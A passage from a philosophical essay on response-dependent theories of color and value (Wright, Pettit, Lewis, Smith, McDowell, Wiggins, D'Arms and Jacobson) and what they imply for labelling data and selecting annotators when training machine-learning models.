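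Speakers find obstacles by noticing disagreements, which they can do before they know who is right, so "no obstacle is present" doesn't just mean "whatever it takes to get the right answer." But a disagreement doesn't show which side to discount. The child and her father could in principle have blamed the daylight. Pettit leaves such questions to common experience and negotiation. In this case there is also a good reason to blame the lamp, because a red car and a brown one may look the same under it, while almost anyone can tell them apart in daylight.

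The practice can also fail. In a 2002 paper with Frank Jackson, which the Internet Encyclopedia quotes, Pettit accepts that observers might not converge on any property, even in conditions that seem good for independent reasons. The word would then refer to nothing. Unique green may be such a case. Scientists can partly explain why people choose different wavelengths as unique green, but nobody has found an obstacle that would give us a reason to ignore some of the choices.

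Pettit also has an unusual view of what it is for something to look red. He thinks it consists in what the experience enables a person to do, such as separating red things from others, grouping them together and keeping track of them. Many philosophers think instead that the experience has a private, reddish quality, which allows the person to recognize red things. A camera with a good classifier can do much of what Pettit describes. It would not follow that things look red to the machine, because Pettit also requires that the object manifestly gives the perceiver these abilities. Still, the machine would be missing less on his view than on the one he rejects.

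### A classifier trained on cleaned labels

The child's education resembles a common way of training a classifier. Developers collect labels from several people, remove or correct the unreliable ones, and train the model on the rest. Suppose five annotators label each of 1,000 photographs of cars as "red" or "not red". They nearly always agree about the 900 taken by day but often disagree about the 100 taken at night under orange streetlights. If the developers keep only the photographs on which at least four annotators agree, they will discard most of the night photographs.

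The classifier will then learn mostly from good conditions, as the child did. But it won't have learned why the other photographs are missing. Shown a car under a streetlight, it may confidently label it "not red", while the child would say she can't tell in this light. The developers could reduce the problem by keeping the night photographs and training the model to predict when people disagree. They could also label the lighting itself, so that the model learns to adjust for the effect of streetlights in new photographs.

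Cleaning labels can also violate Wright's third condition. Suppose the developers remove every annotator who calls a maroon car red, because they have already decided that maroon isn't red. The remaining annotators agree with the developers, but only because the developers chose them for agreeing. Screening annotators with a standard test for color deficiency avoids this problem.

Neither the developers nor the child's community can find an error by looking for disagreements if everybody makes it. If all five annotators use screens that make red look brown, they may all call a red car brown. To find the error, someone has to look at the car itself, or at least use a different screen. Speakers who use the word "red" every day will probably do this sooner or later, but a finished dataset stays the same until somebody decides to check it.

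### What the order of determination changes for a learner

A concept doesn't have to be response-dependent for a machine to learn it. Square fails Wright's test, yet machines learn shapes from labeled examples. The vision-language models that Sun and colleagues tested did better on shapes seen from a new angle than on colors in changed lighting, though the two tasks may not be equally hard.

Response-independence helps a learner in one respect. A machine trained on people's judgments of shape may learn to judge the square patch of horizontal stripes taller than it is wide. Developers can correct this by training it on measurements, and it may then become more accurate than anyone who judged the patch by eye. A machine could also become better at color than any single person, by predicting what normal observers would agree on in good light. But if Wright's account of red is correct, the machine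 would have no further standard for correcting those observers as a group.

Response-dependence is useful because it limits how wrong the best responses can be as a whole. Suppose a model disagrees with the best observers about 5 of every 100 objects. If the question is whether the objects are red, and the observers' judgments settle this, the model is wrong about exactly those 5. If the question is whether the objects are square, the observers may be wrong too, say about 10. The model could then be wrong about as few as 5, if all its disagreements fall on the observers' mistakes, or as many as 15, if none do.

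Response-dependence means that the best observers' responses can't be wrong, but real labels don't always come from those observers. Suppose hurried annotators disagree with the best observers about 8 objects in every 100, and the model disagrees with the annotators about 5. Even for red, the model could then be wrong about anywhere from 3 to 13 objects.

The guarantee is also weaker on some theories of color than on others. It is strongest for Wright, who thinks that the best judgments determine what is red. Pettit thinks that responses don't make anything red, but his theory gives a similar guarantee because anything that looks red when there are no obstacles is automatically an instance of what "red" refers to. Macdonald denies that color depends on perceivers at all, but she thinks a theory of color must respect the idea that colors are as they look to normal people in normal circumstances.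 If she is right, a machine trained on good responses would do about equally well, though the reason would be that people are good at detecting colors.

Even on Pettit's view, a whole community can be wrong about a color for a long time. In a town where people see a certain cloth only by orange lamplight, everyone might agree that it is brown without noticing any obstacle to judging its color. If a trader then takes the cloth outdoors and it looks red, the townspeople learn that it was red all along. Only judgments that would survive every such correction are guaranteed to be right, and no community can be sure that it has found every obstacle. (If people's eyes changed instead, whether the cloth was still red would depend on whether "red" is tied rigidly to the responses people have now.) A machine trained on the town's labels from before the trader arrived would keep calling the cloth brown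 until someone gave it new labels.

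## Theories that explain values by human responses

The simplest way to fill in the response schema for values is with a purely causal theory, on which a joke is funny if and only if it makes people laugh, and an act is good if and only if people approve of it. Few philosophers defend this theory, because people also laugh when they are nervous and approve of things they later regret. But it would let us answer questions about value just by watching how people react. The theories in this section all allow people's actual reactions to be mistaken, which makes value harder to observe.

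### Firth's ideal observer

Roderick Firth, in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), kept ordinary moral reactions, such as approval, as the response R but idealized the subjects S. On his theory, an act is right if and only if any ideal observer would react to it with a certain kind of approval. An ideal observer knows every nonmoral fact and can imagine all of them vividly. It is consistent and calm, has no desires that single out particular people (including itself), and is otherwise like a normal person. The conditions C add very little because Firth's description of the observer already includes them.

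Firth arrived at these qualities by considering how people criticize each other's moral judgments. A woman judging a quarrel between her brother and his neighbor, for example, might look for more facts, try to imagine the neighbor's side, and discount her loyalty to her brother. An ideal observer has made every correction of this kind. Firth also wanted moral claims to be true or false regardless of who makes them, and a standard that refers to no actual person or society seemed to provide this.

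If Firth is right, a poll can't settle a moral question, because nobody who answers it is an ideal observer. Better evidence would come from how people's reactions change as they learn more and become less partial. For example, suppose supporters of a dam tend to change their minds after visiting the village it would flood, while opponents don't change theirs after learning how many homes it would power. This would be weak evidence against the dam, since real people never come close to knowing everything, and it would be no help if two ideal observers could disagree.

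### Lewis on wanting to want

In 1989, Smith, Lewis and Johnston proposed three more theories in *Dispositional Theories of Value*. They had discussed the subject extensively beforehand but still disagreed.

David Lewis held that a thing is a value if and only if we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of his part of the symposium, notes that this raises five questions. His answers were roughly these:

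1. What is valuing? It is wanting to want something. An addict may want a drug and wish he didn't, so he desires the drug without valuing it.
2. What kind of thing can be a value? Anything a person can want to want, including things that concern that person in particular, such as being loyal to one's own friends.
3. Which conditions are ideal? Those in which we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, so that we grasp what it would be like as well as knowing facts about it.
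4. Who are "we"? Lewis left this loose. A speaker may begin by making the claim about all of humanity, then retreat under challenge to most people, or even to the two people talking.
5. How strong is the "if and only if"? Lewis offered it as a definition. He said it doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been disposed differently, but that it comes "too close for comfort".

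Lewis wanted a theory that required nothing we don't already believe in, so he reduced facts about value to facts about human psychology. His theory needs no special moral facts or special ability to detect them. It also explains why values tend to motivate people, since valuing is a kind of wanting, and it allows for mistakes, because someone can be wrong about what she would want to want if she imagined it properly.

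Lewis proposes that we find out whether something is a value by imagining it as fully as we can and noticing whether we want to want it. Someone considering a quiet life by the sea would have to imagine the long winter evenings as well as the view. Researchers could do better than one person's imagination by asking people who have lived both by the sea and in a city. It would still be hard to know when anyone had imagined enough, and vivid imagination can mislead. A medical student who imagines an operation in full detail may feel sick and stop wanting to want to be a surgeon, which seems a poor reason to conclude that surgery isn't worth doing. But what people would want to want under the right conditions is a question about psychology, so a large enough study of people in those conditions would answer it.

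### Smith and Johnston on reason

Michael Smith began with a puzzle about moral judgments. They seem to express beliefs, and someone who judges that an act is right normally has some motive to do it. But having a motive requires a desire, and a belief is not a desire, so it is hard to see how a moral belief could be necessarily connected with a motive.

His solution was to make the belief about a desire. On his theory, an act is right if and only if the agent would want to do it if she deliberated in accordance with valid principles of reason. Someone who believes this about an act and still has no desire to do it is irrational by a standard she accepts. R is a desire, S is the agent, and C is deliberation that follows these principles.

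Smith explained how reason could require moral concern by comparing it with a requirement that hardly anyone disputes. Suppose a man thinks it desirable to get fit and knows that he could do so by running, but sees nothing desirable about running, even as a means. He has made a mistake in reasoning. Smith's example of a moral principle, which he called limited altruism, has a similar form: if you can relieve someone's pain by doing something, then doing it is to some extent desirable. If the principle is valid, a person who knows he can relieve someone's pain but doesn't want to is making the same kind of mistake as the man who sees nothing desirable about running.

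Smith thought only a theory like this could make sense of moral disapproval. The philosopher Philippa Foot had suggested that people might care about justice as the citizens who defended Leningrad during the siege cared about their city. Smith replied that someone from Leningrad has no reason to think a Berliner mistaken for loving Berlin, because people tend to love the place where they grew up. If caring about justice were like this, disapproving of a selfish person would be like Smith's dislike of people who grin constantly, which he said he would readily give up if he had a way and a reason to. But we think justice deserves our concern, and Smith took this to mean that the reasons for caring about it would persuade any rational creature who asked whether to care.

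Lewis objected that counting a disposition to value the right things as part of rationality would only "juggle terms". His complaint seems fair unless someone can show that limited altruism is valid without already assuming that relieving pain is good. On Smith's theory, settling a moral question would require a demonstration like this, which no survey could provide. Smith accepted that there might be no valid principles of this kind. In that case, either every claim that an act is right would be false, or we would have to accept a less ambitious meaning of "right".

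Mark Johnston also included reason in the conditions, but he didn't try to list its principles. On his account, something is a value if and only if substantive reason supports valuing it. Substantive reason covers which goals are worth having as well as how to achieve them, so the account doesn't reduce value to psychology as Lewis's does. If the account is true, we settle whether something is a value by weighing the reasons for and against valuing it.

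In a later paper, Johnston argues that feelings are also a source of knowledge. He holds that people who have never been moved by the particular ways in which things are charming, banal or horrific don't know those values. A machine without feelings would then seem unable to know them, though it might still learn which things other people find charming, much as people blind from birth learn how colors work.

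### McDowell on responses that things merit

J. L. Mackie argued that if objective values existed, they would be "queer", unlike anything else we know of. They would have "to-be-pursuedness" built into them, so that recognizing a good thing would be enough to motivate a person to pursue it. Recognizing a thing's size or weight doesn't do this. Mackie concluded that there are no objective values, and that ordinary moral claims are all false because they assume there are.

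John McDowell replied in "Values and Secondary Qualities" (1985) that Mackie had wrongly assumed that values must resemble primary qualities. It would be strange if a shape, which has nothing to do with human responses, could require one. But we can't explain what it is for a tomato to be red without mentioning how it looks to people, and we don't conclude that its redness is an illusion. The tomato is red even in a closed refrigerator, so a quality can involve human responses and still belong to a thing before anyone notices it.

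McDowell also distinguished values from colors. A red thing only has to cause a certain experience, but values are linked to responses that are "not merely elicited but merited" (McDowell 2006, *Response to Dan López de Sa*). For example, a harmless spider may terrify everyone in a room without being dangerous, while an odorless poisonous gas merits fear even if nobody is afraid of it.

This makes it harder to fill in the schema. R depends on the value, and might be fear, admiration or disapproval. S is people who can recognize the value, and C requires that they respond because they see a reason to. Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?*, summarizes the theory as the claim that moral qualities are dispositions "to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents". "Merited" and "appropriate" are evaluative words, so the theory fails Crispin Wright's requirement that we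 describe S and C without presupposing the facts in question.

López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, argued that one reading of McDowell's reply to Mackie preserves the reality of values but doesn't answer Mackie, while the other answers him but puts the reality of values in doubt. McDowell responded that Mackie was objecting to the idea that anyone who recognized a value would be motivated by it, not to the "crazy idea" that values would influence people who can't recognize them. The possibility of people who are blind to values no more shows that values are unreal than the possibility of people without color vision shows that tomatoes aren't red.

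In the same reply, McDowell says that people's understanding of values is still developing, and that his theory must not imply that they already have everything right. He adds that someone who is right may be unable to persuade everybody, since a person can fail to see the force of a good argument through no fault of her own. On this theory, neither agreement nor disagreement settles a question of value, and we have to judge how good the reasons for the response are.

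### Wiggins on amusement and the funny

Simon Blackburn instead thinks values seem to be part of the world because people react to a world that contains no values, then project their reactions onto it. He describes moral qualities as the children of our feelings, whereas traditional realists think the qualities give rise to the feelings.

In *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, McDowell (1988) grants that projection may explain why some things seem disgusting in themselves. We can identify nausea without first knowing what "nauseating" means, so it makes sense to say that we project it. It is less clear what we would be projecting when we find something funny. The response can't be just an urge to laugh, because people also laugh from embarrassment. It has to be amusement, and perhaps we can't explain amusement except as finding something funny. If so, neither the feeling nor the quality comes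 first, and McDowell suggests that they are siblings.

He credits this idea to David Wiggins, who wrote that an adequate theory must treat mental states and their objects as "equal and reciprocal partners". In "A Sensible Subjectivism?" (1987), Wiggins describes how a quality and a response might develop together. People begin by grouping things that amuse them. They then discuss what these things have in common and whether they all deserve amusement. The discussion changes what amuses them, which changes what they put in the group. A small child may laugh whenever anyone falls over. A few years later she laughs when a pompous man slips while boasting about his balance, but not when her grandmother slips on the ice. Her idea of what is funny has narrowed, and her amusement has become more discriminating.

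For Wiggins, R is a response such as amusement, S is people who take part in this process, and C includes the criticism that has refined the response so far. To decide whether a joke is funny, we compare it with other jokes and consider what is enjoyable about it. This can be frustrating because, as McDowell notes, trying to persuade someone that a joke is funny is usually self-defeating. He also acknowledges the risk that people will pass off their own taste as good judgment, but he thinks we can reduce it by examining our judgments critically, without needing a standard from outside humor.

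Agreement alone is not enough to make a value judgment true. McDowell imagines that everyone comes to prefer the same flavor of ice cream. This coincidence of tastes wouldn't show that they had discovered a fact about which flavor is best. To speak of truth about values, we need to be able to distinguish changing someone's mind with good reasons from manipulating her into agreement.

### Value as what makes an emotion fitting

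Many later theories generalize the idea of merit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, these theories explain facts about value by facts about which responses are fitting. A person is admirable, for instance, because it is fitting to admire her. This is a middle position between G. E. Moore's view that nothing can explain goodness and Lewis's view that psychology explains it completely. Who can fittingly respond may depend on the value. Anyone may fittingly be in awe of something awesome, but shame about a shameful act is fitting only for the person who did it and perhaps for people close to that person. Socrates' question to Euthyphro applies here too, since critics say it is fitting to value a thing because it is valuable, not the other way around.

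D'Arms and Jacobson (2023), in *Rational Sentimentalism*, apply this approach to emotions that they think all humans share, such as amusement, disgust and shame. On their view, shameful things are those that make shame fitting, whether or not anyone feels it. In a review of the book, Jonas Olson (2023) explains that D'Arms and Jacobson sharply separate fitting emotions from morally good ones. Amusement at a racist joke may be fitting because the joke is funny, but still be morally wrong. They call it the moralistic fallacy to conclude that a joke isn't funny because it is wrong to be amused by it. Conversely, if a truck driver kills a child through no fault of his own, guilt isn't fitting, but we may admire him for feeling it.

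D'Arms and Jacobson defend the claim that an emotion such as anger is sometimes fitting by looking for a deep and wide human concern behind it. A concern is deep if people couldn't get rid of it, or could do so only at great sacrifice, and wide if it shows up in many of their other commitments. Psychologists could investigate both. But Olson points out that people's hostility toward outsiders might also be deep and wide, and nobody should conclude from this that xenophobia is fitting. D'Arms and Jacobson already allow in their book that critical reflection undermines some human tendencies. Olson accepts that xenophobia might be one of them, but asks why anger couldn't be another. *The alchemists* (2025) questions more generally whether D'Arms and Jacobson can base values on facts about human feelings while also treating those values as fundamental.

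The best-known difficulty for all these theories is separating fitting reactions from merely useful ones. In an example from PhilPapers' *Buck-Passing Accounts of Moral Value*, a demon will destroy humanity unless you admire a saucer of mud. This gives you an excellent reason to admire the mud but doesn't make it any more admirable. Conversely, in a hypothetical case from an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people who desire happiness are less likely to get it. They have a good reason not to desire happiness, but it is no less desirable.

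Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason problem. It also arises without demons, for example when an employee who wants a promotion tries to be amused by her manager's jokes. We want to say that only reasons to do with the jokes' funniness count, but a theory meant to explain funniness can't say this without being circular. McHugh and Way's *Fittingness First* avoids the problem by treating fittingness as basic instead of explaining it by reasons. But this leaves fittingness unexplained and doesn't help someone who can't tell whether a reaction is fitting. Olson similarly objects that D'Arms and Jacobson leave it unclear how anyone could know which reactions are fitting.

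### The theories side by side

| Theory | Response R | Subjects S | Conditions C | What would settle a question of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Laughter, approval | Whoever is present | Whatever they happen to be | Watching people react |
| Firth | Moral approval | Ideal observers | Full knowledge and impartiality, already part of S | How an ideal observer would react, which real people can only estimate |
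| Lewis | Wanting to want the thing | "Us", loosely specified | Fullest imaginative acquaintance | What people want to want after imagining it fully |
| Smith | Desire to do the act | The agent, with the same result for any rational agent | Deliberation by valid principles of reason | Showing that a principle is valid and applies |
| Johnston (1989) | Valuing | People who can weigh reasons | Substantive reason favors the response | Weighing the reasons |
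| McDowell and Wiggins | A merited response, such as amusement | People able to recognize the value | They respond for good reasons, after criticism | Argument and comparison with other cases |
| D'Arms and Jacobson | A shared human emotion | Humans, or those the value concerns | The emotion is fitting | Evidence of a deep and wide concern that survives reflection, plus a judgment about whether the emotion fits |

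### A cruel joke that makes everyone laugh

Suppose a man at an office party tells a joke in which he imitates a colleague's stutter. All 30 listeners laugh, including the colleague, and someone records it. We want to know whether the joke was funny and whether anything about it was good.

On the simplest causal theory, the joke was funny if it made its audience laugh. The recording has 30 people laughing, so by this theory the joke was funny. If the theory required amusement instead of laughter, the recording would not be enough to show this. Berys Gaut observes that laughter can express anxiety, derision or embarrassment, or nothing at all when nitrous oxide causes it. Interviews after the party might show that 15 people were amused, ten laughed because the manager was laughing, and five, including the colleague, were embarrassed.

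Lewis's theory is about value in general and doesn't define "funny", so we have to ask whether enjoying jokes like this is a value. We can't tell from the recording or the interviews. Each guest would have to imagine such jokes as fully as possible, including what it is like to hear your own stutter used as entertainment by people you will see again on Monday, and then notice whether she wants to want them. Some of the 15 who were amused might wish that they hadn't been. But if every guest still wanted to want such jokes, Lewis would have to accept that enjoying them is a value for that group. He could avoid calling it a value for "us" only by counting people outside the party as part of "us".

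On McDowell's theory, we have to ask whether the joke merits amusement and whether telling it merits disapproval. Both might be true. McDowell notes that a joke in bad taste may still be extremely funny, while the moralists Gaut describes claim that a joke isn't funny if it expresses bad attitudes. The joke might be clever and well timed, or it might have got its laughs only because the stutter sounded odd. It was crueler because the colleague had done nothing to provoke it and could hardly object without spoiling the party. The recording shows none of this. Even if all 30 guests decided after careful thought that the joke was harmless, they might be wrong, because they might all be insensitive to what made it cruel.

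A system trained on recordings to predict laughter could therefore be perfectly accurate and still answer only the causal theory's question. Answering Lewis's question would require information about what people would want to want under conditions that don't occur at any party, and answering McDowell's would require a judgment about whether people's responses were merited.

### Whether circularity matters

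McDowell explains values by merited responses, but we can't tell which responses are merited without making value judgments. This circularity looks like a serious flaw, but his defenders can reply, as Wright does about red, that he isn't trying to define values in other terms. We can also learn from a circular account. McDowell's implies, for example, that cruelty depends on human feelings and that a strong feeling alone doesn't prove that anything was cruel.

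The circle also doesn't stop people from correcting their mistakes. McDowell holds that we can criticize any value judgment by relying on other value judgments, as long as we don't try to suspend all of them at once. Dictionary editors similarly correct one definition using words that the same dictionary defines.

This reply seems adequate for a philosophical account, but a training target has a different job. Developers often train a model by minimizing its total error on labeled examples:

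error = Σ (f(x) − y(x))²

Here f(x) is the score the model gives to joke x, and y(x) is the correct score according to the label. The developers could set y(x) to 1 if the joke merits amusement and 0 if it doesn't. That may be a good description of what they want, but they can't calculate the error until someone decides which jokes get a 1.

Developers might take labels only from annotators who can recognize what merits amusement. Suppose six of ten annotators say that jokes about stuttering merit amusement, and four say that they don't. Whichever group the developers take their labels from will agree with those labels, and so will appear to have good judgment. The rule therefore can't help them choose between the groups. Philosophers can leave the question open, but developers need a value of y(x) before they can calculate the error.

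They could instead ask every annotator whether each joke deserves amusement and use the average answer. This target isn't circular and is probably better than recorded laughter, because guests who laughed only to please the manager could now say so. But it measures people's opinions about merit, which McDowell thinks can be wrong. It also brings back the problem of the wrong kind of reason. If annotators know the company drops people who often disagree with the majority, they have a good reason to give the popular answer, whatever they think of the joke.

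A machine may still be able to learn what merits a response. People learn "funny" even though the account of it is circular, and McDowell suggests that learning to tell amusement from other kinds of laughter may be the same as coming to find things funny. A model could learn from people's laughter, from their criticisms of jokes, and from the occasions when those criticisms changed someone's mind. It might then notice that the guests at the party would have condemned the same joke about a colleague's limp. But if it concluded that they were wrong to laugh, its developers would have to use their own sense of what is cruel to judge whether it had learned something or made a mistake.

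## Who counts as a suitable judge

An optician can test whether someone has normal color vision without knowing the colors of the things that person will later judge. Crispin Wright argued in 1988 that nobody can pick out good moral judges this way, because deciding who judges well is already a moral decision. If he is right, premise 4 of the argument from color fails for the blank S, and developers who want a machine to learn values have to make moral judgments of their own before they collect any labels.

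### Jones's remark

Wright's example is the judgment that a remark of Jones's was "culpably insensitive", which means that the remark was insensitive and Jones was to blame for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his conditions for judging this well. The judge must:

- examine Jones's motives, the consequences of the remark, and the consequences Jones could have foreseen;
- make no mistake about logic or nonmoral facts;
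- take account of everything morally relevant;
- give the matter full attention;
- be morally suitable, by accepting the right moral principles or having the right intuitions or feelings;
- have no doubt that all these conditions hold.

Suppose Jones says "You look well rested!" to a colleague who has been away for a funeral. A judge can find out whether Jones knew about the funeral, and how the colleague took the remark, without deciding whether Jones was to blame. But we can't check a judge's moral principles in the same way. Two judges may agree on all the facts and still give opposite verdicts, because one thinks adults should shrug off careless words and the other thinks colleagues owe each other more care than that. To say which of them has the right principles, we have to decide how much care colleagues owe each other, and that largely settles whether Jones was to blame.

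The suitability condition therefore fails two of Wright's four requirements for a response-dependent concept. It isn't independent of the moral facts, and it isn't substantial, because a judge who has the right principles and makes no other mistake is bound to get the right answer. Dropping the condition doesn't help, since a callous person could meet all the other conditions and still judge wrongly.

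A standard vision test is enough to pick out suitable observers of color, but Wright says that whether someone meets the conditions for being a suitable moral judge is partly and "irreducibly, a moral question". He concludes that the comparison with color gives people a false confidence in the objectivity of morals.

The problem may extend beyond the suitability condition, because the judge must also consider everything "morally relevant", and people disagree about what that includes. For example, they would disagree about whether it matters that Jones is the colleague's manager.

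Wright's argument is less of a problem for McDowell, who holds that values merit responses and never claimed to describe the judges in neutral terms. It is a serious problem for anyone who needs such a description, as developers hiring annotators seem to.

### How one company screened its annotators

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the criteria OpenAI used to hire about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

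| What applicants did | How the researchers scored it |
|---|---|
| Flagged text likely to provoke strong negative feelings | Agreement with the researchers' own labels, with a cutoff of about 75 percent |
| Ranked several answers by overall quality | Agreement with the researchers' rankings, with a cutoff of about 75 percent |
| Wrote answers to delicate requests | The researchers' ratings, with a cutoff of about 6 out of 7 |
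| Named the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognize sensitive speech | The applicant's own report |

In the first three tests, the researchers' opinions counted as the correct answers. That is a sensible way to find people who will do a job as the company wants, and much of the job had little to do with morality. For the moral part, though, it resembles a color test in which the right answer is whatever the examiner sees. The screening also had no obvious effect on agreement. Screened contractors agreed with each other on about 73 percent of comparisons, and a group hired without the screening test agreed on about 77 percent. Companies may well choose annotators differently now.

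A cutoff like this can remove one side of a moral dispute without anyone intending it. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants see nothing wrong with remarks like Jones's, while the other 30 and the researchers find them insensitive. Everyone agrees about everything else. If six of the 20 test questions involve such remarks, the 70 applicants score 70 percent and fail, and the remaining 30 will all judge Jones insensitive. If only four questions involve such remarks, the same 70 applicants score 80 percent and pass, and most of the panel will excuse him.

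### Testing only facts, attention and consistency

The obvious fix is to test applicants only on what an examiner can check without taking a moral position. Applicants could read the story about Jones and say whether he knew about the funeral. They could also judge the story, then judge it again an hour later with a few unimportant details changed. These tests would catch careless readers, and they resemble the screening for the smell panel, whose members had to rate the same smells twice.

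This approach achieves most of the independence that Wright asks for, but it doesn't produce agreement. In *Truth in Ethics*, Wright (1995) lists sexual morality, individual freedom, the status of animals, suicide and mercy killing as subjects on which people may disagree without being ignorant or reasoning badly. A panel that passed every factual test might still split evenly over mercy killing. An accurate report of the split would have some value, but the project would have no verdict to give a machine as correct.

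A test of consistency can also depend on moral assumptions. An annotator who condemns a remark from a manager but excuses it from an intern is inconsistent only if rank makes no moral difference. The test is neutral only when it changes details that all sides consider irrelevant.

### Hume's true judges

David Hume faced a similar problem in judging beauty. In his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), he made the standard the joint verdict of "true judges", people with good sense, delicate feeling and practice who have compared many works and are free of prejudice. He illustrated delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste a barrel of wine. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

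The key lets us test the tasters without first deciding how good the wine is. Researchers could test annotators in the same way by hiding a veiled reference to the recipient's illness in one of two otherwise identical messages and seeing who notices. They could also give annotators practice and comparison by training them on a wide range of cases. Hume's list is therefore much more useful to someone hiring annotators than "accepts the right moral principles".

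However, the key shows only that the tasters were right about the leather and the iron, not how much these spoiled the wine. Someone who notices the veiled reference to an illness may enjoy it, and bullies are often good at noticing what will hurt. Freedom from prejudice is also easier to recognize in a critic than in a moral judge. A critic mainly has to forget whether the author is a friend or an enemy, but people disagree about whether favoring one's own family is a prejudice or a duty.

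Hume accepted that good judges may differ because of temperament, age or country. A reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and be right to enjoy each. Hume also thought that readers should forgive an old poet's mistaken beliefs about the world, but that a reader who is confident of his moral standard shouldn't set it aside for a poem that presents vicious conduct without condemning it. Hume's judge thus brings a moral standard to the poem, and the list of qualities doesn't explain how we know that standard is right.

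Using judges of taste as a model may face a more general obstacle. In *A Structural Disanalogy between Aesthetic and Ethical Value Judgments*, Strandberg accepts that people debate the two kinds of judgment and are motivated by them in similar ways, but argues that the judgments differ in their basic structure.

### Taking ordinary people as the standard

Developers could instead use statistically normal people as judges, as the standard for color does. Wright uses normal observers in his account of red because "ideal" observers would be right by definition. Developers could draw a random sample of 1,000 adults without having any opinion about Jones.

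A developer must decide which population to sample. Wright describes a view on which the standards of moral argument are real but belong to a particular culture, nation, period or age group. On this view, sociologists would have to find out how far the standards extend. A developer who holds it can honestly label the results as, for instance, what adults in Canada considered insensitive in 2026. Those results would be useful to a company that wants to avoid offending Canadians.

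If normal people are the judges, the results may not be about insensitivity. Someone who understands the word "insensitive" can easily suppose that most people in her office are insensitive, and she may be right, whereas someone who understands the word "red" can hardly suppose that most people with normal eyesight are wrong about tomatoes in daylight. So an equation between being insensitive and seeming insensitive to normal people would be independent and substantial, as Wright requires, but nobody could know it just by thinking about the concept, which he also requires.

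Averaging people's judgments can also hide what a minority notices. The color standard leaves out anomalous trichromats, although they can tell apart some lights that look identical to everyone else, but this matters very little to paint factories. The few people who notice what is wrong with a remark about deafness may be deaf themselves, and ten deaf people in a sample of 1,000 can barely affect the average. The developers could give deaf people's answers more weight, but deciding how much, and for which remarks, would again be a moral choice.

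### Letting judges and judgments correct each other

People's moral opinions usually affect whom they trust for moral advice, and that advice in turn affects their opinions. A woman may trust a friend's judgment because the friend has been right about difficult cases, and then change her mind about a new case because the friend disagrees with her. Annotation could work similarly. Developers would start with a provisional panel and provisional verdicts, ask for reasons, and revise either the panel or the verdicts when they conflict.

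Wright's account of moral truth fits this procedure. On this account, a moral claim is true if it is "superassertible", meaning that we can justify it by ordinary moral standards and it stays justified however much more we learn or think about it. Suppose the panel excuses Jones because he didn't know about the funeral. Then someone points out that the office had told everybody that morning, and that Jones never reads messages about his colleagues. The excuse now fails, and if no further fact or argument would restore it, then on this account it is true that Jones was to blame. We can say this without first listing the suitable judges.

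Wright acknowledges that, on this account, if people's moral sensibilities improve, they do so by approaching an equilibrium that people can assess only by using those same sensibilities. So nobody can confirm from outside morality that the panel is getting better. Wright also thinks it would take a lot of work to show that moral thinking tends toward an equilibrium at all.

A simple statistical version of the method shows what can go wrong. Researchers can estimate each annotator's reliability from how often he or she agrees with the consensus, then use the estimates to calculate a new consensus, and repeat. A standard weight for a yes-or-no question is

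weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the annotator's estimated reliability. Suppose ten annotators agree about 80 of every 100 remarks. On the other 20, six of them always say "insensitive" and four always say "not insensitive". If we begin by trusting everyone equally, the six win. They now agree with the consensus every time, so we might put their reliability at 0.99, which gives each of them a weight of 4.6. The four agree with it 80 percent of the time, which gives each of them 1.4. In the next round the six win by about 28 to 6. But if we had begun by trusting the four, they would have won the first round and then the second, by about 18 to 8. Each result confirms itself.

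This method is good at finding careless annotators, but it treats a minority with different moral views as if they were careless too. Discussion is better because a minority of four can persuade the other six, as the person who knew about Jones's unread messages did. Panels that begin with different views can still reach different conclusions after discussion.

Blackburn makes a related complaint in *Ruling Passions* that theories like McDowell's and Wiggins's, which base values on a shared human sensibility, encourage a conservative complacency. Ross and Turner reply that Blackburn's own theory encourages it just as much. That may be a fair defense of the theories, but people who mostly approve of each other's judgment can become complacent whichever theory is true. A panel could reduce this danger by including people who are likely to challenge its shared judgments, such as the people the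 remarks are about.

Mutual correction seems the best of these methods, because it is how people ordinarily improve their moral judgment and because it openly treats the choice of judges as a moral matter. Wright points out that someone who accepts this view doesn't have to tolerate every opinion. She can call a callous judgment a moral failing, as long as she accepts that it looks like a failing only from a moral point of view. A project could still begin with the tests of attention and factual understanding, which take little effort and favor nobody, and save discussion for cases that remain disputed. If the researchers then remove an annotator for callousness, they should report that reason instead of calling the removal quality control.

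### Blackburn on moral and color judgments

In 1985 Blackburn listed several differences between judging colors and judging values, one of which affects who counts as a suitable judge. Scientists can study the mechanism by which people detect colors, down to the pigments in the cones, but they have found no comparable organ for detecting values. An optician who finds that someone lacks a type of cone has a reason to distrust that person's color judgments without examining any of them, whereas we can assess a moral judge's reliability only from her judgments.

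The other difference is what a person must know to use the words properly. Anyone who calls one act wrong and another right must accept that the acts differ in some further way, such as in their motives or results. Someone who denies this doesn't understand moral words. Things of different colors also differ physically, at least in how they send light to the eye, but people learned this by investigation, and a child can use "red" properly without knowing it. So it is fair to ask a moral annotator to point to some such difference between two cases, whereas a color annotator can just say that two patches look different.

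Macdonald describes Blackburn's view that color judgments state facts while moral judgments express feelings. On this view, a suitable judge would be someone whose feelings we endorse, and she would have nothing further to detect. Wright objects that moral argument is too much like ordinary reasoning for this to be right. Suppose someone agrees that stealing is wrong, and that if stealing is wrong, then helping a thief is wrong, but denies that helping a thief is wrong. She has made a logical error. But on an early version of Blackburn's theory, she only lacks an attitude that she would approve of having, which is a much smaller fault. Blackburn has since proposed other accounts of such arguments.

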